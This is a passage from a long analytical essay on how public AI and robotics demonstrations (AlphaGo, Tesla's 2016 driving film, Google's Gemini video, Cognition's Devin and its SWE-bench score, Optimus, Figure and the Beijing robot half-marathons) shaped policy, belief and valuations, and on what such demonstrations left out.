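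This is good evidence that the match affected at least the timing of the policy. The head of government gave it as a reason, and two days is too short for much else to have happened. The evidence that the match created the policy is weaker. ETNews' *Need for Public and Private Corporation Is Urgent*, published on the day of the last game, already mentions a planned task force and AI research institutes. It connects them with both AlphaGo and the "fourth industrial revolution", a slogan from that January's meeting in Davos. The follow-through is hard to trace. A year later Korea Exposé reported an investment of 20.2 billion won in AI projects and a plan to train 6,500 experts. That sum is about 2% of the pledge, though the pledge had years to run and the figure may not cover every programme.

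A bigger claim is that AlphaGo influenced Chinese government policy. On 20 July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Two unnamed professors who had advised on the plan told the New York Times that the Go defeats had played a part. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) repeats their description of AlphaGo as a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite of 1957 that alarmed the United States into spending on science. Kai-Fu Lee, who runs a venture-capital fund in Beijing, used the same phrase in his book *AI Superpowers*, in a passage reprinted by TVO. The phrase later appeared in American policy writing, such as a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center (2020).

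This account looks better supported than it is because it has been repeated. Several later versions go back to the two professors, and Lee's fund stood to gain from excitement about Chinese AI. There is a little independent evidence that officials cared about the games. Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017) notes that the authorities blocked live coverage of Ke Jie's defeat.

However, China's AI planning began before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol in 2016. Zeng (2020), in *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, cites a count that found 11 provincial AI plans in 2015 and nine more in 2016, and argues that the national plan mostly raised these local schemes to a higher level. Fudan University's *Dean Feng was elected as the expert of the compilation group* (2016) shows that by September 2016 the science ministry had commissioned a long-term strategy aimed at leadership in 2030, so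 Ke Jie's defeat in May 2017 cannot have started work on the national plan. Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017), in *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, explain the plan by China's habits of central planning and the science ministry's wish to stay relevant, and do not mention AlphaGo.

Lee Sedol's defeat came six months before that commission, so it could have helped people who already wanted a national plan get one. That fits both the professors' account and Zeng's, but it is a much weaker claim than saying the match set off China's AI policy.

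### What the audience made of AlphaGo

The best figures on how the match changed individual beliefs come from *Social networks and inference about unknown events* (Bae, Cha and colleagues, 2017), a study of whether people with loosely connected friends make better predictions. Students at Seoul National University forecast the games by phone. Of the 43 with complete data, about three-quarters expected Lee to win most or all of the games, and only about ten correctly predicted the result of the first. When questioned again a month later, in April, 37 responded. None of them still thought Lee was the stronger player, and about 80% rated AlphaGo slightly or highly superior.

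That large change was reasonable, because the students were drawing conclusions about Go from games of Go. Most rated the machine only slightly superior or level, which fits a 4–1 score fairly well. Their knowledge of the games was largely second-hand, since on average they watched little more than one on television and read news about three or four. The survey did not cover whether they now expected more from AI in hospitals or offices, so it could not detect mistaken inferences from Go to other kinds of work.

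*Us vs. Them* (2017), a paper at CHI, the main conference on how people use computers, comes closer to that question. Its researchers, who had funding from the Korean government, interviewed 22 people about their experience of the match. The participants spoke of AlphaGo as an "other", comparable to a human being, and feared it might return as a threat to their existence. Such interviews can show what form people's unease took, but 22 participants are too few to establish how common it was, and some of it may have come from films and earlier warnings.

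Go players reacted differently. Minocher read 837 posts about AlphaGo, written between 2016 and 2020 on an English-language Go forum. Before the Seoul match, many members thought that beating Fan Hui proved little, while an editorial in *Nature* was already predicting that such machines would "demand faith". The players asked instead whether the program could help them analyse their games. DeepMind did not release AlphaGo, so enthusiasts built an open alternative, Leela Zero. The players had years of practice and could judge the program's moves without DeepMind's help.

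Viewers still defer to Go programs now that the programs are familiar. *When AI Becomes Routine* (2026) examines ten years of Korean Go broadcasts, in which commentators now routinely consult programs, and codes 619 messages from viewers' live chat. Viewers took up the AI's judgement in 20% of messages when the commentary drew attention to it, against 6% at comparable moments when it did not. Most of these viewers deferred to the AI, and one wrote that its judgement was "the proof". A few argued with it. The paper treats the result as preliminary because the sample is small and a single person did the coding.

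## Recorded product demonstrations: Tesla, Gemini and Devin

A company that films its own product controls far more than IBM or DeepMind did in their matches. Viewers rarely learn what the company left out, but they did learn a good deal about the omissions in three well-known films, made by Tesla in 2016, Google in 2023 and the start-up Cognition in 2024.

### Tesla's self-driving film

In October 2016 Tesla published a film of a Model X driving on suburban streets, a highway and city streets. The car stops at a red light and parks at the end. According to the opening caption, the man in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons" and the car was driving itself. Elon Musk, the chief executive, tweeted that the trip involved "no human input at all". Tesla had just begun selling an option called Full Self-Driving Capability, but the software for it did not yet exist.

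Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, explained how the film was made when he testified in July 2022 in a lawsuit over a fatal 2018 crash. Reuters' *Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies* (2023) made his testimony widely known the following January. The team had chosen the route in advance and used a 3D map of it. The system Tesla had released to customers could not stop at a red light or start at a green one. On practice runs, drivers had to take over, and a test car hit a fence. Elluswamy said the film was meant "to portray what was possible to build into the system", rather than what customers could have in 2016 (Fortune, 2023).

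The caption may have been accurate for the few minutes on screen, since Elluswamy's reported testimony doesn't mention anyone steering during the final take. But most viewers would have taken it as a statement about the cars Tesla was selling. They needed to know about the map, because a car that relies on a specially prepared map can drive itself only where somebody has made one. They also needed to know about the failed runs, because one clean trip along a rehearsed route is weak evidence on its own.

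Tesla didn't tell viewers that the film showed something they couldn't buy, and the film was still on its website when Reuters reported Elluswamy's testimony. His explanation would be a fair defence of a concept car at a motor show, where visitors know they can't buy what they see.

### Google's film of Gemini

Google introduced its Gemini models on 6 December 2023. It needed a success, because OpenAI's ChatGPT had led the market for a year and an error in an advertisement for Google's chatbot, Bard, had embarrassed the company that February. Google released a video called "Hands-on with Gemini" with the announcement. In it, a person draws a duck, moves objects about and makes gestures, while a voice chats with Gemini about what is happening. Gemini appears to watch, listen and answer almost at once.

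Google's staff took still images from the footage and sent them to Gemini with typed prompts, according to The Decoder's *Gemini co-lead Oriol Vinyals addresses criticism of Google DeepMind's staged multimodal demo* (2023). Nobody had spoken to the model, and it had not watched any video. In one scene Gemini seems to work out for itself that a hand is playing rock, paper, scissors, but SiliconANGLE (2023) reports that the typed prompt for that scene contained the clue "Hint: it's a game".

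The staff had therefore done part of the work that Gemini appears to do in the film. A model that watches live video has to pick out the moments that matter and when to respond. In this case, people selected the moments and, in the rock, paper, scissors scene, also told the model what kind of answer to look for. The recognition was real, and The Decoder accepted that the models had the underlying abilities, but the task was easier than the one shown in the film.

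Google said in its defence that it had disclosed all this. In the film's YouTube description, it wrote that "latency has been reduced and Gemini outputs have been shortened for brevity" (latency is the delay before an answer), and it linked to a blog post showing how its staff had prompted the model. When the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson asked, Google confirmed that it had used still images and typed prompts, according to Deseret News (2023). Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president, then told a conference that the film was "completely real", as were all its prompts and responses (Fortune reported her remarks on 11 December). Oriol Vinyals, one of Gemini's leaders, said the film showed what people might build with the model and was meant to inspire developers.

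This is a better defence than Tesla's, because anyone who followed the link could read the actual prompts on the day of the launch. The warning in the description was much less useful, because a viewer who reads that Google shortened the delays will naturally assume that the conversation took place, only more slowly. Hsiao's answer has a similar weakness, since the typed hint is nowhere in the film. Popular Science's *Google announces Gemini, its ‘multimodal’ answer to ChatGPT* first reports that Gemini identified the duck "in real-time", then quotes the warning, and only then explains the still images.

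### Devin and SWE-bench

Cognition, a San Francisco start-up with about ten staff, introduced Devin on 12 March 2024. Devin is an *agent*, a program that uses AI models to carry out a task in many steps. It could use a command line, a code editor and a web browser. Scott Wu, the chief executive, announced it in *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (2024), a post with several short films, a benchmark score and a waiting list. The post also mentioned $21 million from investors led by Peter Thiel's firm, Founders Fund. Many reporters repeated the company's description. Slashdot's *Cognition Emerges From Stealth To Launch AI Software Engineer 'Devin'* passed on a VentureBeat report that Devin could handle entire projects "end-to-end". Hardly anyone outside the company could try Devin, so they had to rely on the films and the score.

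The score came from SWE-bench, a benchmark of 2,294 real problems from popular open-source software written in Python. Each problem starts with an *issue*, a bug report or request that someone posted on the code-sharing site GitHub and a programmer later resolved. The programmer's solution included at least one automatic test that failed before the change and passed after it. A tester gives the AI system the issue and the code as it stood before the solution. The system changes the code, the tester runs the tests, and the system gets credit only if every test passes.

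The scoring does not let a judge give partial credit. In one problem, Devin had to add an option to all the functions that load sample data in a Python library. It changed several of them correctly but missed two, so it received no credit for the problem.

According to Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024), Devin solved 79 of 570 problems, or 13.86%, in a random sample of about a quarter of the benchmark. Because the sample was random, the score on the full benchmark would probably have been between 11% and 16%. For each problem, Devin received one standard prompt, no further help and at most 45 minutes. Cognition removed later versions of the code so that Devin could not look up the real solution, and checked the successful runs by hand for answers copied from the internet. It also published Devin's changes for others to inspect.

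In the launch post, Wu compared Devin's 13.86% with a previous best of 1.96%, and with 4.80% for a model that had been told which files to edit. Both older figures are for Anthropic's Claude 2, and Cognition concedes that neither is strictly comparable. Claude 2 had to write its change from the text it was given, while Devin could explore the code, run it, read the error messages and try again. Of Devin's successes, 72% took more than ten minutes.

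Much of the gain may therefore have come from the harness. The following month, researchers at Princeton released SWE-agent, a free program that gave OpenAI's GPT-4 similar tools, and it solved about 12% of the full benchmark. Without such tools, GPT-4 had scored 1.7%, according to Contrary Research, an investment firm's research arm. SWE-agent's result also makes Cognition's figure more believable, since a separate group got close to it with a model anyone could use.

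SWE-bench had obvious limits as a measure of software engineering. Many of the problems Devin solved needed only a one-line change, and the models inside Devin and its rivals had probably seen much of the code in training. But some problems were practically impossible. In one, the test required an error message whose exact wording the issue didn't mention. When Cognition supplied the tests along with the issue, Devin's success rate on a sample of 100 problems rose to 23%.

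Devin's launch-day score was 13.8% on GitHub issues, which meant it failed about six times out of seven, but many people did not read it that way. *Breakthrough in AI agents*, a post on a discussion forum, quotes a chatbot's summary that praised Devin for completing "real-world coding tasks on Upwork", a website where clients hire freelancers. The words "13.8% of" appear in brackets before "real-world", apparently as a correction, but the corrected sentence is still wrong because Cognition had published no success rate for Upwork.

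### The freelance job

Cognition had shown Devin doing only one Upwork job, in a video. The client wanted to use a computer rented from Amazon to run existing computer-vision models that detect road damage in photographs. In the video, Devin sets up the software, fixes the errors it runs into and produces a report with sample images. Cognition titled the video "Devin's Upwork Side Hustle" and told viewers in the description that they could watch Devin get paid for doing work.

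In April 2024 Carl Brown, a veteran programmer who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, went through the video frame by frame. He first objected that Devin had done a different job from the one the client requested, which was to write detailed instructions for using the models on Amazon's machines. According to 80 Level's *"First AI Software Engineer" Creators Are Accused of Lying*, Cognition gave Devin only the first sentence of the request, which did not mention instructions, and told it to figure things out.

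Brown found that one of the bugs Devin fixed was in a file that did not exist in the client's code. Devin had written the file itself, so it was correcting its own mistake, though viewers may have thought it was repairing someone else's software. Brown also found that the job needed almost no programming. The original code came with instructions that still worked after a one-line change, and he got the models running in about half an hour. Timestamps in the video show that Devin's work stretched over many hours and into the next day. Some of its steps made little sense, such as a command to take the first five lines of a file and then the last five of those five.

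Cognition had also chosen the job. The AI researcher Devansh noticed the words "road damage" in Upwork's search box, so someone had searched for that kind of work. Choosing a suitable example is normal in advertising, but it means viewers can learn very little from the film about how Devin would do on the next job in the list.

Tangermann's *Blame Devin* quotes Brown calling Devin's work "kind of impressive" and the claim that it was doing paid jobs "a lie". Both judgements seem right. Getting someone else's old software to run is tedious, and few programs in early 2024 could have made much progress on it unaided. Devin's slowness matters less than a person's would, because a client can leave a program to work overnight. But the client would still have had to check the result, and Devin had not produced what the client asked for.

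Cognition does not seem to have answered these points one by one. Its technical report, published a month earlier, supports the benchmark score but doesn't cover the Upwork job. Wu later responded to the broader fear the film had raised. "We've never thought about it as replacing humans," he said in TechCrunch's 2026 article *Cognition’s Scott Wu says AI coding agents shouldn’t replace humans*. The launch post partly supports him, since it describes Devin as a teammate that could work alongside a programmer or hand over finished tasks for review. But Cognition also called Devin the first AI software engineer and advertised it as earning money on a freelance site, which gave people reason to think it might replace software engineers.

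### Answer.AI's month with Devin

Outsiders could test Devin once it went on general sale in December 2024 for $500 a month. Three people at Answer.AI, a research and development lab, used it for a month on work they needed done. *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (Husain, Flath and Whitaker, 2025) lists all 20 tasks. Devin succeeded at three and failed at 14, and the testers called the other three inconclusive.

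| Kind of task | Success | Inconclusive | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a new project | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Research | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Analysing existing code | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Changing existing code | 0 | 0 | 5 |

*Results of the 20 tasks, counted from the list by Husain and colleagues.*

Devin did very well on the first task, copying data from a note-taking program into a spreadsheet and guiding its user through the necessary settings on Google's website. After that, the testers could find no pattern in which tasks would succeed. Devin spent more than a day trying to put several applications on a web-hosting service in a way the service did not allow, and made up features that did not exist. One tester spent several hours on Devin's attempts to add a feature, then gave up and wrote it himself in about 90 minutes.

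That unpredictability was worse for a customer than the low success rate. If Devin had succeeded predictably at one job in seven, a user could have learned which jobs to give it. Since the testers couldn't tell in advance which jobs would succeed, they had to check everything, and checking confusing code often took longer than writing it.

The trial was small and informal. The tasks were not a random sample of programming work, and even if they had been, three successes in 20 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 3% to 38%. Several tasks depended on nbdev, an unusual programming tool that is important at Answer.AI and that Devin never managed to use properly. The testers also graded the results themselves, with no fixed standard like the SWE-bench tests. Their 15% is probably close to the benchmark's 13.86% only by coincidence. Still, the testers had no stake in Cognition, reported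 every task and explained each verdict, so readers can dispute individual verdicts, which the Upwork film did not allow.

Other users' accounts were mixed. A Stanford researcher who had tried Devin on a real project wrote in *Hands-on Experience with Devin* that Answer.AI's post "resonated". tuliren (2025), in *Thoughts on Devin after four months*, was more positive and compared Devin to three to five interns for each engineer. This user thought it was worth $500 a month, though it still failed when a task became slightly more complex.

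This time the headlines exaggerated Devin's failures. TweakTown's *World's 'first AI software engineer' fails 85% of its assigned tasks* counted the three inconclusive results as failures. The testers' figure was 70%, and one of the inconclusive tasks was the one that no programmer could have completed.

### Cognition's valuations

Husain and colleagues ended by complaining that social-media excitement and company valuations have little to do with how useful a product is. Cognition's history is a good case for examining that claim.

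| Date | Event | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Launch of Devin; $21 million round announced | $350 million |
| April 2024 | Brown's rebuttal, then a $175 million round | $2 billion |
| January 2025 | Answer.AI publishes its trial | |
| March 2025 | New round | $4 billion |
| September 2025 | $400 million round | $10.2 billion |
| May 2026 | $1 billion round | $26 billion |
| September 2026 | Round of over $2 billion | $48 billion |
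| December 2026 | Round of over $3 billion | $78 billion |

*The valuations up to March 2025 come from press reports at the time, and the later ones from announcements by Cognition.*

Cognition had already raised the first round when it published the films, so they cannot have caused it. They could have contributed to the second round, which raised the valuation almost sixfold within weeks of the launch. Sales did not drive that increase, because hardly anyone could buy Devin yet, and Cognition later said that its annual revenue from Devin was still only about $1 million that September.

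But investors had several other reasons to pay more. They knew the benchmark score and could ask for a private trial. The three founders had won gold medals at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. Investors were also putting a lot of money into the whole field, and Contrary Research estimates that companies building this kind of software received $8.2 billion in 2024. In *Anatomy of a Viral Product Video*, sallysliu argues that the Upwork film was valuable because it made the story of AI disrupting a profession look real. That is plausible, but we can't know what Cognition would have been worth without the film.

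Newspapers reported at the end of March 2024 that Cognition was in talks to raise money at a valuation of about $2 billion. Brown published his rebuttal after that, and the deal still went through at the same valuation. In 2025 Cognition's valuation doubled within about two months of Answer.AI's report. Neither criticism stopped the company from raising money, though its valuation might have been higher without them.

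By 2026, revenue growth explained the rise in Cognition's valuation. Cognition's *Do it all with Devin* (2026) gives the company's revenue run-rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, as $492 million in May and almost $900 million in September. In December it was over $1.4 billion. The valuation stayed at a nearly constant multiple of the run-rate, about 53 times in May and September and about 56 times in December. Some of the revenue came from Windsurf, a rival coding product that Cognition bought in July 2025.

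A multiple of more than 50 is still a bet on rapid growth, and not everyone thought it sensible. Dina (2026), in *Cognition funding talks value the Devin maker at $75bn*, quotes the technology critic Ed Zitron asking why the company needed $5 billion. But an investor who bought shares at the $4 billion valuation, two months after Answer.AI's trial, had a large paper profit by December 2026. Husain and colleagues could also be right, since they were describing the product as it was and the investor was guessing what it would become.

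### Devin in late 2026

The failures of 2024 and early 2025 are a poor guide to the Devin that companies now use. Cognition (2026) announced on 3 December that customers were accepting nearly twice as many of Devin's changes each day as in September. It names Goldman Sachs, NASA and Mercedes-Benz among its customers, and reports that the bank Citi has given Devin to 14,000 engineers. About a fifth of Devin's sessions now involve security work. A newer product, Devin Bots, maintains a whole area of a company's software without having to be assigned each task.

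These figures come from the seller, and a count of accepted changes doesn't measure how large or difficult they were. But customers would not keep paying more than $1 billion a year for a tool that fails 14 times out of 20. Other coding agents have also improved, and the best ones in late 2026 often finish jobs that would take a skilled programmer a day or more.

Much of the improvement came from the AI models that Devin runs on, most of which other companies built. Cognition's *A review of OpenAI’s o1 and how we evaluate coding agents*, from September 2024, found that Devin was better at finding the root cause of an error when it used OpenAI's o1-preview instead of GPT-4o. Anthropic reports that Devin's accepted changes per week rose 3.5 times after it adopted the model Claude Sonnet 3.6. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison because it supplies models to Cognition, and the number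 of users may also have grown. But in both accounts, a better model made the same product noticeably more capable.

Benchmark scores also rose quickly. Devin had set a record by solving 13.86% of a random sample of SWE-bench problems. About a year later, by the end of March 2025, a system described in Augment Code's *#1 open-source agent on SWE-Bench Verified by combining Claude 3.7 and O1* (2025) had solved 65.4% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that programmers had checked were solvable. Those problems are easier than Cognition's sample, which explains some of the difference but far from all of it.

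### False or early

In the companies' defense, much of what they filmed has since become possible. Google took about a year. *Multimodal Modeling on the Double* describes how Gemini 2.0 Flash, the next generation of the model, could take in video and speech and respond in real time. The Upwork job that Devin got wrong in 2024 would be simple for a good coding agent now. Tesla took much longer, starting a small robotaxi service in Texas in June 2025, almost nine years after its film. The robotaxis had newer hardware than the car in the film and an employee in the passenger seat.

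Each company nevertheless claimed to show what its product could do at the time. Tesla told viewers that the car was driving itself, and Cognition told them that Devin was doing paid work. Later progress does not make those statements true when they were made. Drivers deciding whether to watch the road and managers deciding whether to hire a programmer need to know what the product can do now. The films were misleading for these people, though Google's was less so because Google published the prompts.

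The failed demonstration could also lead people to underestimate the technology's future progress. Brown showed that Devin had not done the client's job, but he did not show that programs of this kind were many years away. After his rebuttal, 80 Level concluded that human engineers would not be out of work "any time soon". The film and its flaws were both weak evidence about whether that prediction was right.

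Viewers also could not tell from a film alone whether the product would ever do what the film showed. In 2018 the start-up Nikola released footage of an electric truck that seemed to be driving along a road but was rolling down a hill, and in 2025 the company went bankrupt. The Devin launch gave viewers better evidence by including a benchmark score, since other researchers could test later systems on the same problems and try to match it. The Princeton group did so within weeks.

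## Humanoid robots on stage and in races

Nobody can edit out a robot's failures during a live show, as they can in a film, but a hidden operator can still control the robot. That possibility matters a great deal for humanoid robots, which have arms, legs and roughly human proportions, because their makers hope to sell them as workers that need no operator.

### Who is moving the robot

Robot makers use three kinds of control. In remote operation, also called teleoperation, a person controls the robot, often by wearing a motion-capture suit whose movements the robot copies. A scripted robot performs a sequence programmed in advance, as dancing robots often do. An autonomous robot computes its movements as it goes, using data from its own sensors.

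A robot can combine remote control with autonomous software. *Tesla Demonstrated its Optimus Robot* (2024), a blog post based on an interview with the roboticist Christian Hubicki, explains that a distant operator cannot keep a two-legged robot upright, because balance depends on constant small corrections. Software on the robot has to make these corrections, even while a person controls the arms.

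Spectators see only the movement, and the same wave of the hand could come from any of the three. At the Tesla event described below, Hubicki and other roboticists recognised remote operation from the robots' arm movements, their different voices, and their instant replies with gestures. Most viewers don't know these signs, and the signs may become less reliable, because many autonomous systems now learn from human demonstrations and may come to move like the people who taught them.

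Camera work can also hide the people working with a robot. Just Tech's *Behind the Curtain*, by an observer inside a humanoid laboratory, describes a demonstration where the camera operator stayed close to the team but kept only the robot in the frame.

Some companies now label their videos "no teleoperation." Gizmodo's *Robot Makers Try to Reassure Public They're Legit* traces the habit to a video Elon Musk posted of Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, which a person off camera was controlling. The label is useful, but viewers have to trust the company, and it doesn't rule out a script or repeated failed attempts. In Ars Technica's *The skeptic's guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet*, the robotics researcher Dipam Patel advises checking the playback speed, because robots are usually slow and companies often speed up the footage.

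Remote operation is a legitimate way to develop a robot. Sanctuary AI says openly in *AI Robotics and the Case for Teleoperation* that people control the robots in most of its videos, and defends this as a step towards autonomy. If an operator can make a robot fold a shirt, the robot's hands are good enough for the job and only the software is missing. A viewer who doesn't know about the operator will think the software exists too.

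### Optimus at Tesla's party

On 10 October 2024 Tesla held an event for investors, Wall Street analysts and fans at a film studio's lot in Burbank, California, mainly to present the Cybercab, a planned driverless taxi. A group of Optimus robots also walked in, danced, poured drinks and played rock, paper, scissors with the guests. Musk told the crowd that Optimus could babysit, mow the lawn and walk the dog, and might eventually cost $20,000 to $30,000. He did not mention any human operators on the webcast.

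Tesla employees elsewhere oversaw many of the Optimus robots' interactions with guests at the Cybercab event, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla Optimus bots were remotely operated at Cybercab event* (2024), a Bloomberg story based on unnamed people familiar with the matter. The robots walked by themselves. Musk had asked for them only about three weeks before the event, which left too little time to prepare the software.

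Tesla's disclosure on the night seems to have depended on guests asking. In one guest's video, a robot serving drinks says that a human is assisting it, and Hubicki knew of no operator who had lied when asked directly. People watching the webcast could not ask. A week later, Axios' *Tesla Optimus humanoid robot needed human help at AI event* (2024) reported that a Tesla engineer, Milan Kovac, had also acknowledged the help. Tesla had left out similar context in its 2016 driving film.

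Analysts and investors came to different conclusions. Dan Ives, an analyst at Wedbush, wrote that the robot was "potentially much closer to a reality" than people had thought before the event. Gene Munster, who runs an investment firm, admitted it had "fooled" him, though he thought it gave a glimpse of the product's potential. Morgan Stanley's analysts understood that people were helping to run the robots. In a note quoted by InsideEVs, they called the show "more a demonstration of degrees of freedom and agility", which is a fair description of what a remotely operated robot can show.

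Tesla's shares fell about 7% the next morning. McKenna (2024), in *Elon Musk’s robotaxi event proves a flop, driving Tesla shares down 7%*, links the drop to the lack of detail about the taxi. The hidden operators were probably not the cause, because Bloomberg did not publish its story until 14 October. Many guests thought Optimus was the best part of the evening, so the robots may have softened the disappointment.

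Tesla then released a video of Optimus, labeled with the playback speed and whether the robot was autonomous. The robot did only some of what guests had seen it do at the party. Tesla filmed the video in a controlled setting, and the number of takes is unknown. The video is still probably a better guide than the party to what the software could do in October 2024.

### Two half-marathons in Beijing

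A presenter has less control over a race than over a party, and the result depends on recorded times. The Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area, an agency that promotes industry in a district of Beijing, held a half-marathon for humanoids on 19 April 2025 and another on 19 April 2026. Both times, people ran a parallel course behind a barrier or in separate lanes. *Robots lose against humans in half-marathon* (Godbole, 2025) reports that the organisers of the first race called it a show of technological prowess and did not expect the robots to win.

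| | April 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Entrants | 21 robots | more than 100 teams |
| Time limit | 4 hours | 3 hours 40 minutes |
| Winning robot | Tiangong Ultra | an autonomous robot by Honor |
| Winning time | 2:40:42 | 50:26 |
| Winner's average speed | 7.9 km/h | 25.1 km/h |
| Remote control | no separate category | time multiplied by 1.2 |

*The two Beijing races. The speeds follow from the times and the 21.1-kilometre distance.*

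Many robots broke down in the first race. Bloomberg (2025) reported that one fell at the starting line, another's head came off, and a third collapsed and broke into pieces. Only four finished within the time limit. Smithsonian Magazine (2026) puts the total at six, including those that finished late.

The robots had a lot of human help. Newsday (2025) describes teams of navigators, operators and engineers accompanying them, and the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *UBTECH-backed robot triumphs in historic half-marathon* (2025) adds that some trainers physically supported their machines. Teams could change batteries, and could send in a backup robot with a ten-minute penalty, according to TechNode (2025). Tiangong Ultra needed three battery changes, so its time of 2:40:42 depended on its team as well as the robot. It finished more than an hour and a half behind the fastest man.

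In 2026 the organisers let teams choose between autonomous navigation and a human operator, but added 20% to the time of any robot steered by a person. About 40% of the robots navigated autonomously, according to Michigan Public's *A humanoid robot sprints past the human half-marathon world record in Beijing* (2026). The first robot over the line, built by the phone maker Honor, had a human operator and took 48:19, as CGTN (2026) reported. The penalty raised its time to 57:59, so the title went to an autonomous Honor robot that had finished in 50:26. Two more autonomous Honor robots took about 51 and 53 minutes.

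The 1.2 multiplier is arbitrary, but any multiplier above about 1.05 would have produced the same winner. The small gap between the two robots also suggests that Honor's software could steer nearly as well as a person on a marked road. Viewers at the Tesla party could not tell how Optimus's software compared with a human operator.

The winner also beat the human world record of about 57 minutes, and most headlines focused on that. The improvement in a single year was enormous, and editing could not explain it. Du Xiaodi, an Honor engineer, told PBS (2026) that the robot had a powerful liquid-cooling system and legs about 95 centimetres long, modelled on those of outstanding athletes. Du thought the cooling and structural reliability might later be useful in industry.

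A race tests those things well, along with balance, endurance and steering, but a robot could win without having fingers or being able to open a door, follow a spoken request or tell a full cup from an empty one. The same is true of sprints. *China is exploring humanoid robots for war* (Walia, 2026) notes that Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in under nine seconds at the World Humanoid Robot Games later in 2026. That is faster than Usain Bolt, but a factory manager could learn little from it about whether the robot could pack a box.

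### Figure's factory, conveyor belt and apple

Figure AI, a Californian start-up that Brett Adcock founded in 2022, mainly develops robots to handle objects. Its best-known early customer was BMW, which tried the Figure 02 robot at its plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. BMW Group called the test successful and said the two companies were preparing the robot for use in production.

Adcock went further in February 2025, saying that a "fleet" of Figure's robots was already at work in the plant. A BMW spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that until some time in March a Figure robot had operated there only outside working hours, practising picking up and placing parts. Adcock made the claims while Figure was reportedly trying to raise $1.5 billion at a valuation of nearly $40 billion, according to The Mimic, a robotics site. He threatened legal action over Fortune's article.

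At a technology conference, an interviewer later asked Adcock whether BMW was running a pilot or paying for something of commercial value. *Figure AI CEO skips live demo, sidesteps BMW deal questions onstage* reports that he talked about how much Figure learned from running robots every day, but gave no details of the contract. A factory trial can be valuable, but "fleet" suggests a commercial deployment, and BMW's account supports only a trial.

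Figure's live stream in May 2026 was much better evidence. Its robots picked up small packages at the company's headquarters and placed them on a moving belt with the barcode facing down. Adcock said that nobody was controlling them remotely. According to a digest of Business Insider's May 2026 report, the robots had sorted more than 30,000 packages after 24 hours, an average of one every 2.9 seconds. Adcock said a skilled person takes about three seconds. Because the robots worked in public for a full day, Figure had little room to choose the best take, and viewers could see the pauses and mistakes.

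The task was narrow, however. Market Briefs reported that the belt was a loop that kept bringing back the same packages. The stream tested stamina and repetition far more than the ability to handle unfamiliar parcels. An executive at Agility Robotics, a competitor of Figure, said it was "more like a science project". Ayanna Howard, the dean of engineering at Ohio State University, who had no such rivalry, also thought the robots were far from being autonomous warehouse workers.

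Figure's most informative result attracted less attention than its films. In September 2026 the company reported that its robots had completed 237 of 420 household trials, or 56%, across 30 homes, according to Modern Robotics' *Leader spotlight* (2026). Figure ran the trials itself, and nobody independent has tested its robots in homes, but it published the failures as well as the successes and used homes where the robots had not trained. A household could not rely on a robot that fails at nearly half its chores, though few people would have expected even this success rate a few years earlier.

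Two months later, Figure went back to making short videos. On 18 November, Musk said that most humanoid demonstrations were staged, and that a robot that had learned to pick up an apple might not find it if someone moved the table. Five days later, Adcock replied with a 41-second video in which a Figure 03 robot fetches an apple, a person moves the table, and the robot fetches the apple again. He called the demonstration fully autonomous.

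In the video, Figure's robot does the task that Musk, a rival, had given as an example, but Figure chose the room, the table and the take. Even a robot that succeeded only 56% of the time would have about a 91% chance of at least one successful take in three attempts. Musk isn't a neutral critic either. In July he had told investors that viral humanoid demonstrations were scripted or remotely controlled and that Optimus would be the first robot able to do general work, as the Chinese site IT之家 reported in *马斯克：当前网络爆红的人形机器人演示都是远程遥控或剧本* (2026). He has now promised his own authentic demonstration.

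### Performance and competence

MIT News quotes Rodney Brooks, a retired MIT professor who co-founded the company that makes Roomba vacuum cleaners, as saying that seeing a robot do one thing well "fools us into thinking that it has the same general competence as a human".

Someone who can run a half-marathon can almost certainly also carry a shopping bag and find the kitchen, because human abilities tend to occur together. Robots acquire abilities separately, so a robot may run well and be unable to do anything else. A human shape makes it easier to overestimate what a robot can do. Brooks argues, in TechRadar's *Quote of the day by roboticist Rodney Brooks*, that a robot's appearance "makes a promise about what it can do". Jonathan Hurst, a co-founder of Agility, told Ars Technica that viewers see a dancing robot arm as merely cool, but expect a dancing humanoid to do whatever a human dancer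 could. He added that many start-ups exploit this to raise money.

Both men have commercial interests here, since Brooks's company makes wheeled warehouse robots and Hurst's humanoids compete with Figure's. Still, the evidence mostly supports them. MIT Technology Review, as summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026), found that the most advanced robots can do complex tasks they have seen before but are very likely to fail at anything outside their training data. This may be starting to change, as a model from the start-up Physical Intelligence nearly managed to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, which it had not learned to do.

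Brooks's forecast is more doubtful than his point about inference. In a 2025 essay, he predicted that investors would lose a lot of money on today's humanoids over the next 15 years, and that people would then mostly forget these robots. Chris Paxton, an AI and robotics researcher quoted by the Deccan Herald, disagreed. A robot that fails outside its training in 2026 may succeed there by 2030, and the winning half-marathon time fell by more than two-thirds in one year.

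The makers' best defence of public trials is that they expose real failures. Yicai's *Robots Race Humans at World's First Marathon for Andorids in Beijing* gives product development as a purpose of the 2025 race, and Adcock made a similar case for daily factory work. The races partly support this defence. Overheating joints were a known problem in 2025, when Tiangong Ultra relied on air cooling, and a year later Honor's robots had liquid cooling. Engineers may also have learned a lot from the robots that fell over. But this does not answer Brooks, who is talking about what spectators conclude from the robots that stay up. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, told Ars Technica that the real measure is many trials in real surroundings. If a robot pours a glass of wine, he would want to know whether it can pour from any bottle into any glass.

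### The money

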